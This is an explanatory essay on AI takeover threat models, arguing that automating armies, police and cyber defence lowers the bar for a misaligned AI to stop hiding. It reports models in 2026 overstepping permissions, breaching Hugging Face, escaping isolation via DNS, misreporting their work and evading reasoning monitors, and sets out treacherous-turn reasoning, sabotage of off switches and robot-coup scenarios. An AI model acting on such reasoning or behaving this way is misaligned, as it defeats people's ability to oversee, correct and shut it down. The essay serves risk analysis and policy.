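# Military, police and cyber automation as the threshold for uncontested AI control

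## Why a misaligned AI would hide, and when it could stop hiding

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. AI safety researchers have worried about such systems for years, largely because they may be hard to spot. A capable system that expects people to shut it down if they discover its aims has a reason to behave well for as long as they are able to switch it off. AI companies, network defenders, police forces and armies would all help stop a dangerous system, and all still depend on human staff. If machines took over enough of their work, a misaligned system might no longer need to hide. This argument concerns possible future systems, and nobody has shown that a present one has such aims.

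An AI can become misaligned without anyone building a hostile machine. Developers train current models partly by reinforcement learning, which gives a system higher scores for certain results. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) explains that if the score misses part of what the researchers want, a model can do well on it without behaving as they hoped. The blogger Scott Alexander gives the usual analogy in *Tales of Takeover in CCF-World* (2023), on Astral Codex Ten. Evolution favoured people who reproduced, but it gave most of them a desire for sex. Nobody could have seen the difference for most of human history, until contraception let people have sex without reproducing.

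### The treacherous turn

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an AI's change from strategic good behaviour to attack the "treacherous turn". In the excerpt *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines years in which driverless vehicles and military robots have occasional fatal accidents, which become rarer as engineers make the machines more intelligent. Everyone concludes that smarter AI is safer AI. A research group then tests a far more general system in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, and finds that it also behaves better as it gets more intelligent. The group lets it out, and disaster follows. The conclusion held only for weak systems. A weak system with unwanted aims cooperates because it would be removed if it defied people, but a system strong enough to win no longer has that reason to cooperate.

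The entry *Treacherous Turn* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, adds a less sinister reason for the early good behaviour. A weak agent often gets more from trade and cooperation than it could take by force, and force becomes the better option only later. On this account, the early cooperation need not be deceptive.

If a misaligned model hides well, good behaviour in tests is poor evidence of alignment, because an aligned model would behave in almost the same way. To take an invented example, suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned. An aligned model would pass their test 99% of the time, and a misaligned model that recognises the test would pass 98% of the time. After a pass, the testers should lower their estimate only to about 9.9%.

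Bostrom warns against defining the treacherous turn too narrowly. An AI might not care about its own survival if it expected its programmers to replace it with a new system that had similar goals. It could accept shutdown, or even malfunction in a reassuring way so that the engineers would trust the next system more. A treacherous turn also doesn't require a long deception. In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI tries to make its project's sponsor happy by doing good work, until it becomes intelligent enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would serve that goal better. If others could still stop it, it might conceal the idea until they no longer could. Such a system would have passed every earlier test without hiding anything.

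### Who would stop it

People who discover a misaligned system have four main responses, and different organisations carry them out.

| Response | Who carries it out |
| --- | --- |
| Switch the model off | The developer, or the cloud company whose machines run it |
| Cut its network access | The developer's engineers, internet and cloud providers, and the security operations centre (SOC) of any organisation it has entered, meaning the team and software that monitor a network and respond to attacks |
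| Withdraw its permissions | Whoever granted them, usually the administrators of the accounts and systems it uses |
| Seize the data centre | Police with legal authority to enter, or armed forces where police cannot get in |

OpenAI used versions of the first three after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. It paused research workloads in which its frontier models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It also reduced "standing privileges", the permissions an account holds whether or not its current task needs them, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. By November, OpenAI was training its frontier models in computer clusters with no live internet connection,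 according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

Any one of these measures can fail. On 20 September a model in training exploited a faulty configuration of DNS, the internet's address system, and got limited internet access despite the isolation. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from IT之家. The company has since built a "Control Room" that can halt further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop order. It works through the infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not rely on each research project to shut itself down. The 35-second figure comes from OpenAI and applies to its own research systems. A stop order would not stop a copy of the model on a stranger's servers. If the owner of those servers refused to help, someone would have to enter the building, and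 the power to do that belongs to the state.

### Open action, uncontested control and the threshold

An AI takes open action when it pursues unwanted aims without hiding them, expecting that people cannot stop it. It has uncontested control when no human group can reverse its decisions by force, by disconnecting it or by refusing to cooperate. The threshold is the degree of automation in cyber defence and coercive institutions at which open action would no longer meet effective resistance. Cyber defence covers the people and systems that detect intruders in computer networks, cut them off and restore service. Coercive institutions are armed forces, police and other bodies that can physically force people to comply.

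The threshold depends on how much military, police and cyber work a society has handed over to AI, as well as on how capable the model is. Imagine the same model in two countries. In the first, where people still do this work, an analyst at a security operations center notices the model copying itself to outside servers. She phones the cloud provider, and a technician cuts the connection. The owner of one server refuses to cooperate, so a judge signs a warrant and police officers unplug the machine. The model could try to mislead or bribe any of these people, but it would have to succeed with many of them quickly.

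In the second country, software sorts security alerts and isolates suspect machines, robots and drones do most of the physical work of policing, and software relays and executes orders to military units. If the misaligned model runs that software or can alter it, the alert never reaches a person. If a minister learns of the problem anyway, the machines that receive her order do not carry it out. People here have fewer ways to act without going through the model, although it is no more intelligent than in the first country.

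A simple inequality describes the choice. Let W be the value, by the AI's own aims, of succeeding through open action, let r be the probability that people defeat the attempt, and let H be the value of continuing to hide. If a defeated attempt is worth nothing, open action pays when

(1 − r) × W > H.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that H is 0.3W. In the first country r might be 0.95, so open action is worth 0.05W, which is less than H, and the model keeps hiding. In the second r might be 0.5, so open action is worth 0.5W, which is more than H. r falls as the model becomes more capable and as the institutions opposing it become more automated, so a moderately capable model in a heavily automated country could face the same odds as a far more capable one in a country with human forces.

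The inequality also implies that an AI might act before the threshold. If its developer is about to retrain or replace it, continued hiding may be worth very little, say 0.04W, and then even a 95% chance of defeat is worth risking. People could therefore face a failed and destructive attempt well before the threshold, the point where resistance stops working. They might also change the AI's calculation by offering it a third option besides hiding and fighting. Alexander discusses an amnesty in which a company or government rewards any AI that admits to being misaligned. He thinks it could not tempt an AI that was able to take over the world, though it might tempt weaker ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who contributed to the essay, worried more about whether the humans would keep their promise.

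This argument depends heavily on the assumption that the model runs the second country's automated forces or can alter them. If the robots obeyed only human officers and ran on software the model could not alter, they might resist it as well as soldiers would.

### How this differs from loss of control

Laws and policy papers mostly use a related term, loss of control. California's Senate Bill 53 lists it among the critical safety incidents that AI developers should report, yet *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common, clear definition in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A single runaway program could meet that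 description even if humans still commanded every army.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring that one or more general-purpose systems be operating outside anyone's control and that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases response planning on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible", since a costly recovery is still worth preparing for. Uncontested AI control falls under "impossible" because nobody still has the means to regain control.

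Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that most of this literature never defines control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because disruption alone can be enough, and that this potential has existed for a long time. Uncontested AI control is much narrower, since an AI has to end up holding the power that people lost. Their framework still helps locate the threshold. A working system of control has to sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. Past the threshold, people might still sense and decide well but be unable to intervene.

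Writers also disagree about whether humans would lose control all at once. Early work on AI risk mostly treated loss of control as a single event, according to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), while some recent work describes it as building up slowly as people drop out of the systems that govern collective life.

### A handover without a revolt

Alexander's essay is an early statement of the slow version, and it mentions in a parenthesis that military automation matters. It starts from Tom Davidson's compute-centric framework (the "CCF" of the title), which forecasts fast but continuous AI progress. In this forecast, people hand large parts of the economy to millions of AI assistants of nearly human ability, and no single model ever gets far ahead of the rest. In Alexander's first scenario, the AIs mostly do what people want. In the second, they are somewhat misaligned, but their aims vary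 so much that they keep a shared system of law and property, and people survive under its protection. Kokotajlo gave something like this second scenario about a 5% chance.

The third scenario compares humanity with the Native Americans after European settlement. One reason a defeated group may survive is that it could still do enough damage to make destroying it not worth the trouble. Alexander expects this to protect people from AIs only for a time, because human power starts high relative to AI power and then declines. He writes that people will give AIs the economy and that "we may have to give them control of the military to stay competitive" with countries that do the same. At some point the AIs would stop worrying about the harm people could do in defeat. That point is close to the threshold, but Alexander considers wealth, technology and numbers as well as arms, and he does not discuss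 police or network defence. The narrower claim that force matters more than production needs a separate argument.

Alexander also explains why people might continue the handover even if they could see where it led. Native leaders who were losing a war invited the British in, their rivals then turned to the French, and after enough such bargains the Europeans owned the country. The United States and China could likewise each put AIs into a few key posts to get ahead of the other, and leave the question of alignment for later. This could happen without any moment at which the AIs "go rogue", though Alexander allows that there might be one. The argument consists of an analogy and a set of stories, and it doesn't measure how likely the outcome is. It does describe how the first imaginary country could become the second through steps that each look sensible to whoever takes them.

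### What is known about current systems

GPT-6.1 Astra is the best-documented recent case of a developer holding back a model over its alignment. OpenAI said on 28 September 2026 that it had shelved the planned October release. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that in some cases the model turned to outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe, though it had become better at finishing work instead of stopping short. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its permitted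 scope and letting it push through obstacles.

False reports and unauthorised actions are misalignment in the ordinary sense, because users do not want them, but they do not show an intention to take control. A model may overstep its permissions to finish a user's job, and a false report may only cover a shortcut. OpenAI had yet to establish the cause when it announced the decision. A treacherous turn would need an aim that persisted from task to task and a plan for reaching it, and the published accounts of the tests describe neither. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise says that loss of control requires both the capability to undermine human control and a propensity to use it. The report judged in February that systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but at levels too low for loss of control. More capable models have appeared since.

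Results from the neighbouring models are mixed. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as another OpenAI model, Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, according to OpenAI's safety overview. GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, scored much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes these findings from OpenAI's documentation in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, concludes that similar scores now mean developers are losing ground, because scores are less trustworthy when a model recognises tests. The findings concern abilities that a hiding system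 would need, but they are not evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra has anything to hide.

OpenAI appears to have decided on its own to hold GPT-6.1 Astra back. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) approves of the decision but objects that a private company should not be the one to make it.

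## Whether force or production decides who is in control

Scott Alexander's story of a slow handover treats arms as one source of AI power among several. A narrower view is that armed force decides who is in control. On this view, a misaligned AI could run most of a country's factories and still have reason to hide, because soldiers could walk in and switch the factories off. If it ran the machines that had replaced the soldiers, it could take the factories whenever it liked. The rival view is that production decides who is in control, because an AI that ran a country's industry could build itself an army.

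If force decides who is in control, a government could hand much of its economy to AI and stay fairly safe by keeping people in its army, police and network defence. That precaution would only delay AI control if production decides.

### The argument in five steps

The case for force runs as follows.

1. A misaligned AI hides its aims because people would respond to open action by stopping it.
2. The response comes from particular institutions: AI developers, network defenders, police and armed forces.
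3. If those institutions act on the AI's decisions, no response comes.
4. Running factories does not protect the AI, because whoever holds force can seize or destroy them.
5. The AI can therefore stop hiding once machines it controls hold the force, whoever runs the factories.

The opening step assumes an AI that plans ahead and cares how the world turns out. An AI that only wants to finish a report by this evening would gain nothing from a takeover that takes a month. But developers want AIs that can run a company or a research project for a year, and that probably requires aims that extend at least a year ahead. Whether those aims would extend much further is an open question.

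The third step depends on whether the automated institutions follow the AI. It might run the machines itself, alter their software or feed them false reports, or they might already share its aims. Companies build many products on one base model, a large trained model that supplies the general abilities, and a fault in that model could appear in all of them.

Human plotters must recruit people who might talk. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, drew this contrast in a 2025 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, saying that AIs might find vast conspiracies much easier than people do. The AIs would not all have to be on the same side. Spanish conquerors, for example, fought one another in Mexico and Peru while they were defeating the Aztecs and the Incas.

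A society could make the third step harder. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein suggests using AI systems with a wide range of architectures, so that they think differently and struggle to coordinate. If an army's drones ran on software from an unrelated developer, a misaligned model elsewhere would first have to hack the drones or persuade them to cooperate.

A factory owner keeps the factory because police will remove anyone who tries to take it. In a fully automated economy, people might own nearly all the wealth while doing none of the work and holding none of the weapons. Their property rights would then depend on whether the armed machines enforced them.

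### When open action pays

The simple inequality given earlier treated a defeated attempt as worth nothing to the AI. A fuller rule puts a value on defeat too. Let G be the value to the AI of gaining control, c the value of continuing to comply, f the value of a failed attempt and p the chance of success. Open action has an expected value of pG + (1 − p)f. As long as the AI prefers control to failure, open action beats compliance when

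p > (c − f)/(G − f).

All the numbers that follow are illustrative. With G = 100, c = 20 and f = 0, the AI needs a chance of success above 0.2. If people offered a compliant AI better terms, perhaps by promising to keep it running or giving it some resources for its own aims, c might rise to 50. The required chance of success would then rise to 0.5.

The bar also depends on f, the value of a failed attempt to the AI. If c is 20 and f is −50, the bar is 70/150, or about 0.47. If people treat a defeated AI leniently, so that f is 10, the bar falls to 10/90, or about 0.11. Mercy for an AI caught in the attempt therefore makes an attack more attractive, while an amnesty for an AI that confesses before it acts makes an attack less attractive.

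Automating force raises p, the AI's chance of success. In a hypothetical case, an AI must get past network defenders, police and an army, and has an even chance against each while people staff them. Its overall chance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.13. The AI's chance against any one of these institutions rises to 0.95 when machines it controls replace that institution.

| Institutions the AI controls | Chance of success | Against a bar of 0.2 | Against a bar of 0.5 |
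| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.13 | Keeps complying | Keeps complying |
| One | 0.24 | Acts | Keeps complying |
| Two | 0.45 | Acts | Keeps complying |
| All three | 0.86 | Acts | Acts |

With poor terms for compliance, automating one institution is enough to change the choice, while better terms raise the number to all three. The multiplication assumes that the three institutions fail independently. If all of them ran on the same base model, a single weakness might compromise them all at once, and the AI's chance could jump straight from the value in the top row to the value in the bottom row.

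Automation that the AI cannot compromise, by contrast, lowers its chance of taking control. If a fast automated network defence running on separate software cut the AI's chance at that stage from 0.5 to 0.3, its overall chance would fall to about 0.08. We can therefore tell little about the threshold from the number of tasks machines perform unless we also know whose decisions the machines follow.

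An AI that clears the bar might still wait. For example, the AI that controls one institution has a 0.24 chance of success, but it might expect to control all three in a few years. If it has an even chance of surviving unchanged until then, waiting is worth about 0.5 × 0.86 × 100 = 43. Compliance is then worth 43 instead of 20, so the bar rises to 0.43 and the AI stays hidden. If its chance of surviving unchanged is only one in ten, waiting is worth about 9. That is less than the 20 that compliance is worth anyway, so the bar stays at 0.20 and the AI attacks.

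Besides the risk of replacement, Greenblatt says an AI might move early because people may be about to get better at catching it, or because it is impatient. He hopes safety work can deliberately force misaligned AIs to choose between doing useful work for people and making a risky early move. People could then study a failed attempt and use it to persuade others of the danger. Keeping humans in the armed forces would help, because an AI that never expects to command an army has less reason to wait.

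The rule covers incentives, but an AI may also have inhibitions, such as refusing to kill or deceive people even when its incentives favour doing so. Inhibitions often play little part in classic arguments for AI catastrophe, which are about an AI so capable that it could take over easily and by many routes. If one route required killing, it would take another. With a 99% chance of success, the consequences of failure would hardly affect its decision either.

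This is different for an AI with only a few uncertain routes to control. People would have a realistic chance of blocking some routes by guarding them and others by training the AI to avoid certain acts. Automated forces could undo part of that work. An AI with a strong aversion to killing would have trouble fighting a human army, but it might be willing to give orders to machines that already held every barracks if it expected nobody to resist.

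### Robot armies and the governments that buy them

Greenblatt calls the most direct version of this danger a "sudden robot coup". In his scenario, the United States and China each build a large robot army to keep up with the other, and each believes it can switch its machines off. But the AIs have sabotaged the switches or found a way around them, and the machines take power. In his view this would not require very superhuman abilities. Cyberattacks could disrupt the human response, so the coup might succeed while the robots still looked weaker than the human army. The AI would not need the whole robot army either. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* notes that human plotters have sometimes succeeded with "just a few battalions".

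A remote off switch is the natural safeguard, but the AI must be unable to tamper with the switch or block its signal. Preventing tampering is a reason to seal the switch off, yet it must still receive a signal from outside. Greenblatt doubts that ordinary switches would be reliable enough against a clever system that had time to study them.

In this scenario, government purchasing reduces what the AI has to do for itself. An AI without an army would need to design weapons, find somewhere to make them and keep the work secret. If a defence ministry installs the AI in its own forces, the ministry supplies all of this and adds legal authority, so a model that could not have built an army might still be able to misuse the ministry's.

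Military secrecy could make the problem harder to notice. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, several organisations published accounts that outsiders could learn from. A defence ministry might classify a comparable incident in a weapons programme, and researchers elsewhere would then miss an early warning.

The Pentagon is already trying to buy AI faster. Its AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 requires adoption of frontier models within 30 days of their release, according to War on the Rocks, a defence policy publication. The strategy also created a board that can waive some testing, contracting and hiring requirements. Thirty days gives outsiders little time to find hidden faults in a new model. But adoption could stay confined to a few early-adopter offices unless the department builds up its workforce and infrastructure, according to the same article. A model that drafts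 documents in one of those offices also has far less control than one that commands weapons.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, told Luisa Rodriguez in an October 2025 interview that he expects competition to push people out of military decisions, though he thinks this will take decades. If he is right about the pace, AI may become far more capable long before armies hand many decisions over to it.

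Greenblatt puts more weight on a slower route, which he calls "maybe" the most plausible. In this scenario, people give the AIs everything they need, and the AIs quietly sabotage research into their own alignment but otherwise behave well. They help to cure diseases, industry expands, and most people conclude that the worries were mistaken. The AIs take decisive action only if people become an obstacle, and by then AIs run the armies entirely. This fits the claim that a misaligned AI would wait for control of force. It does not show that force was the deciding factor, because the same AIs also have enormous industry and huge numbers of robots by then.

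### An AI that could build its own forces

One objection is that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human at almost everything, might make existing armies nearly irrelevant by inventing and building better weapons. Greenblatt takes this possibility seriously. He describes a "rogue deployment", in which AIs inside a company use part of its computing power for work that nobody monitors. In his scenario, the AIs design extremely advanced technology such as nanotechnology and arrange the laboratory work needed to produce it. This gives them military power even if nobody has automated an army.

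If such an AI is possible, keeping human soldiers and police offers little protection. In the decision rule, p would be close to 1 whether a society's forces were humans or robots.

The reply is that even a brilliant design has to be tested and built, which takes time and equipment. Greenblatt says that people disagree much about how far intellectual work alone helps with a takeover, and he is unsure where the physical bottlenecks lie. In one scenario from *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, a forum discussion, an AI takes over a country and then builds robots to operate human machinery. The AI must do this quickly and at first invisibly, because it is most vulnerable to outside strikes during this period. An army that still answers to people could carry out those strikes.

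Much depends on how long the AI needs to turn knowledge into usable force and how long people need to notice and respond. If people need six months, the existing armed forces decide the matter when the AI needs two years, but probably not when it needs a week. Nobody has measured either time for a superintelligence, so the objection cannot be dismissed. It weakens as the imagined AI gets closer to human ability, because human engineers with excellent ideas still need years to equip an army.

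Greenblatt also suggests that AIs of only roughly human ability, if fast and well coordinated, might use biological weapons to kill most people without first gaining control of an army. Soldiers would be poor protection against a disease. The AIs' main difficulty would be production, because they would need machines or surviving human helpers to keep their hardware running. Greenblatt does not think the outcome is obvious, and he asks how many robots would be destroyed as people realised what was happening and how much military force the AIs would need against the survivors. Force still matters in his account, but AIs with weapons and no industry would soon stop running.

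### When factories become weapons

Armies use up ammunition, fuel and spare parts, so force depends on production. If AI-run factories supplied everything a human army used, the army could capture the factories but might not know how to operate them. The AI could also weaken the army without fighting, by delivering parts late or hiding backdoors in the software of new equipment. The army would then become less effective every month, even though its officers were still human and loyal.

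This is a serious objection to the fourth step as it stands. Being able to seize a factory is worth much less if the factory then stops working. The step holds better for destruction than for capture, since soldiers can cut a power line without understanding what it powers. They can deny the AI its industry, though perhaps with terrible harm to people who also depend on it.

Civilian robots make force and production even harder to separate. RAND, an American research organisation, warns that millions of widely sold robots could be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". It is concerned about machines that combine mobility, skilled hands and enough onboard computing to run advanced AI. A factory that makes delivery robots is producing goods, but the robots could block a road or overpower a guard if someone changed their software. An AI that controlled those updates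 would not need to spend additional time building an army.

Such robots would fare poorly against tanks, and an army with human crews could probably defeat many of them. They could be more effective against an unarmed technician on the way to disconnect a server. RAND thinks existing security practices for such machines could reduce the danger if people applied them properly, but it finds few, if any, broad restrictions on robot abilities that would not harm economic competitiveness. A sensible measure of the threshold would therefore include civilian robots that the AI could redirect, as well as military and police robots.

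Whether force or production matters more depends partly on how long the conflict lasts. In a conflict of days, the side that already commands working forces has the advantage, and new factories hardly matter. Over years, the advantage usually shifts to the side that can replace its losses. An AI with an automated army but no supplies might win the first week and lose over the following year. Force alone therefore cannot mark the threshold precisely, because uncontested control also requires enough production to outlast the human response. Nor can production alone mark it, as long as people can wreck the factories before those factories produce an army.

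### Control without a battle

An AI might also get its way through people. If it could persuade a president or a group of generals, a fully human army would carry out its decisions. Greenblatt includes superhuman persuasion among the possible routes to takeover, though he is unsure whether an AI could quickly get people to act wildly against their own interests. The forum discussion of robotic infrastructure describes a scenario in which the AI rules secretly through human puppets, because no public would accept its rule openly.

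An AI that ruled through human puppets would still have to hide. A minister could discover the arrangement, and soldiers might refuse to obey once they learned where their orders came from. The AI would have great influence but not uncontested control. Persuasion therefore weakens the claim that an AI needs automated forces to gain power, but only partly weakens the claim that it needs them to be safe once its rule is known.

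Economic dependence could also give an AI control, even if it commanded no force. Suppose one AI runs hospitals, payments and food deliveries, while the army is entirely human. The government could shut the AI down, but people would die in the weeks that followed. Ministers might delay, ask for more evidence and finally accept the AI's terms, even though every institution able to stop it still worked.

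In the decision rule, dependence raises p much as automated force does, because it makes a human response less likely. But a dependent government that still has a loyal army, unlike one that has lost control of force, can change its mind when the situation becomes bad enough and can prepare by keeping backup systems. A well-informed AI would know this, so dependence might encourage it to demand concessions well before it judged it safe to ignore people altogether.

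The slowest path to AI control involves no attack. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that incremental AI development could erode human influence over the economy, culture and the state. Part of the argument is that these systems serve people partly because they depend on human participation. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes and labour has some reason to keep them content. If AI does the work, that reason weakens, even if no AI plans to seize power.

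*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) contrasts such gradual scenarios with the sudden takeovers described by Bostrom, Joe Carlsmith, Holden Karnofsky and others. It examines the paper by Kulveit and colleagues and Atoosa Kasirzadeh's "Perfect Storm" scenario, which combines manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights. According to the critique, gradual scenarios assume, explicitly or implicitly, that AI progress continues uninterrupted. A long pause, or a disaster that frightened governments into action, might break the sequence.

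On the gradual account, people might lose their influence without any AI having had something to hide, so there need not be a moment when a misaligned AI stops hiding. Automated force would still affect whether people could regain that influence. If soldiers and police remained human, a population that noticed the decline would have the means to reverse it. Human forces look necessary for such a recovery, but they would not be enough, because the population would also need to agree that something was wrong and find leaders willing to act. A gradual decline could make both difficult.

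### Deals between hiding and conquest

Goldstein adds a third option, bargaining, to the two that the decision rule gives the AI. Most conflicts do not end in war, because fighting destroys things that both sides want. He applies the bargaining model, which political scientists use to explain why wars sometimes happen anyway. In the model, two sides dispute resources worth 1. War destroys a share d, and the winner takes the rest. If the AI wins with probability p, it can expect p(1 − d) from war, and humanity can expect (1 − p)(1 − d).

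In one of Goldstein's examples, two sides each have a 50% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of what they are fighting over. Each side's expected share from fighting is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so each would rather fight than accept less than 0.4. Both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than 0.4 to war.

The two expectations always add up to 1 − d, so the room for a deal equals d, the share that fighting would destroy. Automated forces would raise p, which would shift the deal towards the AI without changing the room for one. But they might also reduce d, because machines that already guarded every ministry and power station could take over without breaking much. With p at 0.95 and d at 0.02, the AI would expect about 0.93 from fighting, and people could hope to keep no more than 0.07. Under uncontested control, p is 1 and d is close to 0, so people have nothing left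 to bargain with.

Goldstein doubts that AIs and people would reliably reach deals even if their power were roughly equal. They might disagree about who would win a war. If each side gave itself a 70% chance of winning a war that destroyed 20% of the pot, each would demand at least 56% of the pot, and no split could satisfy both. He expects such disagreements because test scores cannot be converted into odds of victory and AIs and humans have never fought a war. Many people may also assume that an AI will always be docile, and so see no reason to bargain with it.

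The other difficulty is that people can't trust a deal to last if AIs are becoming stronger, because the AIs can reopen it later and ask for more. People then have a reason to attack while they can still win, and AIs that foresee this have a reason to strike first. Goldstein considers sudden jumps in power especially dangerous, since rational opponents may be able to adjust their bargain to a steady change. A government that transferred its air force to AI control over a single year would create such a jump.

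Some bargains are hard to reach because they would change who holds power. Goldstein gives the example of an off switch. An AI that agrees to one becomes weaker, and so do people who give one up. A bargain over who commands a drone fleet would have the same problem, because people who handed over half the fleet in exchange for peace would be less able to defend the other half.

Fighting might also be hard to limit once it began. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities because both have cities to lose. AIs may have no civilians or territory, and their data centres may stand in the middle of human cities. In Goldstein's illustration, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does, but a side that shows restraint alone gets nothing. Restraint therefore makes sense only if a side expects the other to show it too, and humans and AIs would have few shared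 customs to base that expectation on.

He proposes several ways to make peace more likely, including better measurement of AI abilities, limits on how fast they grow, and property and contract rights that would let AIs trade with people. Trade and rights make compliance more valuable to AIs, so they would have to expect more from open action before choosing it. But AIs that were good at business might lawfully acquire most of the economy. Some people would accept that outcome if it stayed peaceful, while others would see it as the same loss of control, only slower. In either case, people would have more to offer AIs before automating their forces than afterwards.

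Goldstein restricts his model to AIs with roughly human-level power, because a vastly stronger system would have no need to bargain with people.

### The levels of capability at which force matters most

The argument for force also applies only to AIs within a certain range of ability. If an AI is well below human ability at planning and coordination, automated armies are dangerous mainly because they may malfunction or human enemies may hack them. Such an AI could kill people but could not hold a country afterwards, so the five steps do not lead to uncontested control.

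The argument is strongest for AIs of about human ability, or somewhat above it, that work quickly and run in many coordinated copies. They could plan a takeover and use an army they had been given, but they could not invent decisive weapons in a few weeks or win over every officer. Control of existing forces could therefore turn a hopeless attempt into one with a good chance of success. The AIs would still need supplies, though, and biological weapons or deep economic dependence on AI might let them take over without controlling the armed forces.

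The argument fails for a superintelligence that could create its own means of force faster than people could respond. Human soldiers and police would not deter it for long, and automated ones would only save it some effort. The choice between human and automated forces therefore matters more the longer AI development stays in the middle range. If armies take decades to automate, as Scharre expects, and AI passes through that range in a few years, a misaligned system might not need automated armies to take control.

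## How soldiers, police and officials limit power by refusing orders

Keeping people in the armed forces protects a society only if those people sometimes refuse orders. A president who wants to shut down parliament needs a minister, a general and a colonel to pass down the order, and a few hundred soldiers to carry people out of the building. Any of them can refuse, stall, tell a journalist or join the other side.

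Suppose, with invented numbers, that an illegal order has to pass through ten people and each has a 90% chance of obeying. The chance that all ten obey is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If obedient machines replace eight of them, the chance rises to 81%. This helps a misaligned AI as much as it helps a president, because the AI no longer has to deceive or win over the eight people who were replaced.

This arithmetic assumes that each person decides independently. In a real coup, people watch one another, which can make refusal much stronger or much weaker.

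### Everyone wants to be on the winning side

In *Seizing power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, drawing on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He treats coups as coordination games, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). He rejects the view that they are like battles, won by the stronger side, or elections, won by the more popular one. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that officers on the ground can rarely tell whether a coup will succeed, and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous. They therefore act on what they think other officers will do.

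Suppose a colonel dislikes the plotters of a coup. Standing by the government is worth 1 to him if it survives, joining the coup is worth 0.5 if it succeeds, and ending up on the losing side is worth −1 either way. If p is the chance that the coup succeeds, joining is worth 0.5p − (1 − p) and staying loyal is worth (1 − p) − p, so joining is better when p is above 4/7, or about 0.57. The colonel will therefore join if he thinks the coup is somewhat more likely than not to succeed. If the other colonels reason in the same way, an army may keep defending a government it hates or suddenly desert one it likes, depending on which side its officers expect to win.

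Coup plotters therefore try to convince other soldiers that the coup has already won. A review of Singh's book in Australian Outlook describes his term for this, "making a fact", as bluffing senior officers into thinking that most of the army has already changed sides. Tom Davidson, who forecasts AI progress, gives examples from the book in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP. Plotters seize the radio station and announce that they have won, or they call the top commanders to a meeting, declare that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects. A minority can win this way if the majority never finds out that it is a majority. High-ranking plotters succeed more often, perhaps partly because they have the authority to call such a meeting.

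### Vilnius, Moscow, Leipzig and Seoul

The KGB's Alpha unit took part in an attack on civilians in January 1991 and refused to carry out another seven months later. In the January attack, on the television tower in Vilnius, 14 Lithuanians and one member of the unit died. According to Desk Russie's *Thirty years since the August coup* (2021), KGB officials then concealed the unit's role, and no high-ranking official went to the dead man's funeral. The men felt their superiors had disowned them.

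On 19 August a group led by the KGB chairman, Vladimir Kryuchkov, and the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, announced that it was taking power. It held the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, under house arrest in Crimea. He was due to sign a treaty the next day that would have decentralised the Soviet Union, according to the National Security Archive. Tanks entered Moscow, and demonstrators surrounded them outside the White House, the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin led the opposition.

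The plotters ordered paratroopers and special troops to storm the building on the evening of 20 August, with support from helicopter gunships. Several commanders refused, according to *Night of the Living Coup*, a declassified US Department of Defense history. Alpha's members told their own commander they would not take part. By 21 August the coup's leaders had given up.

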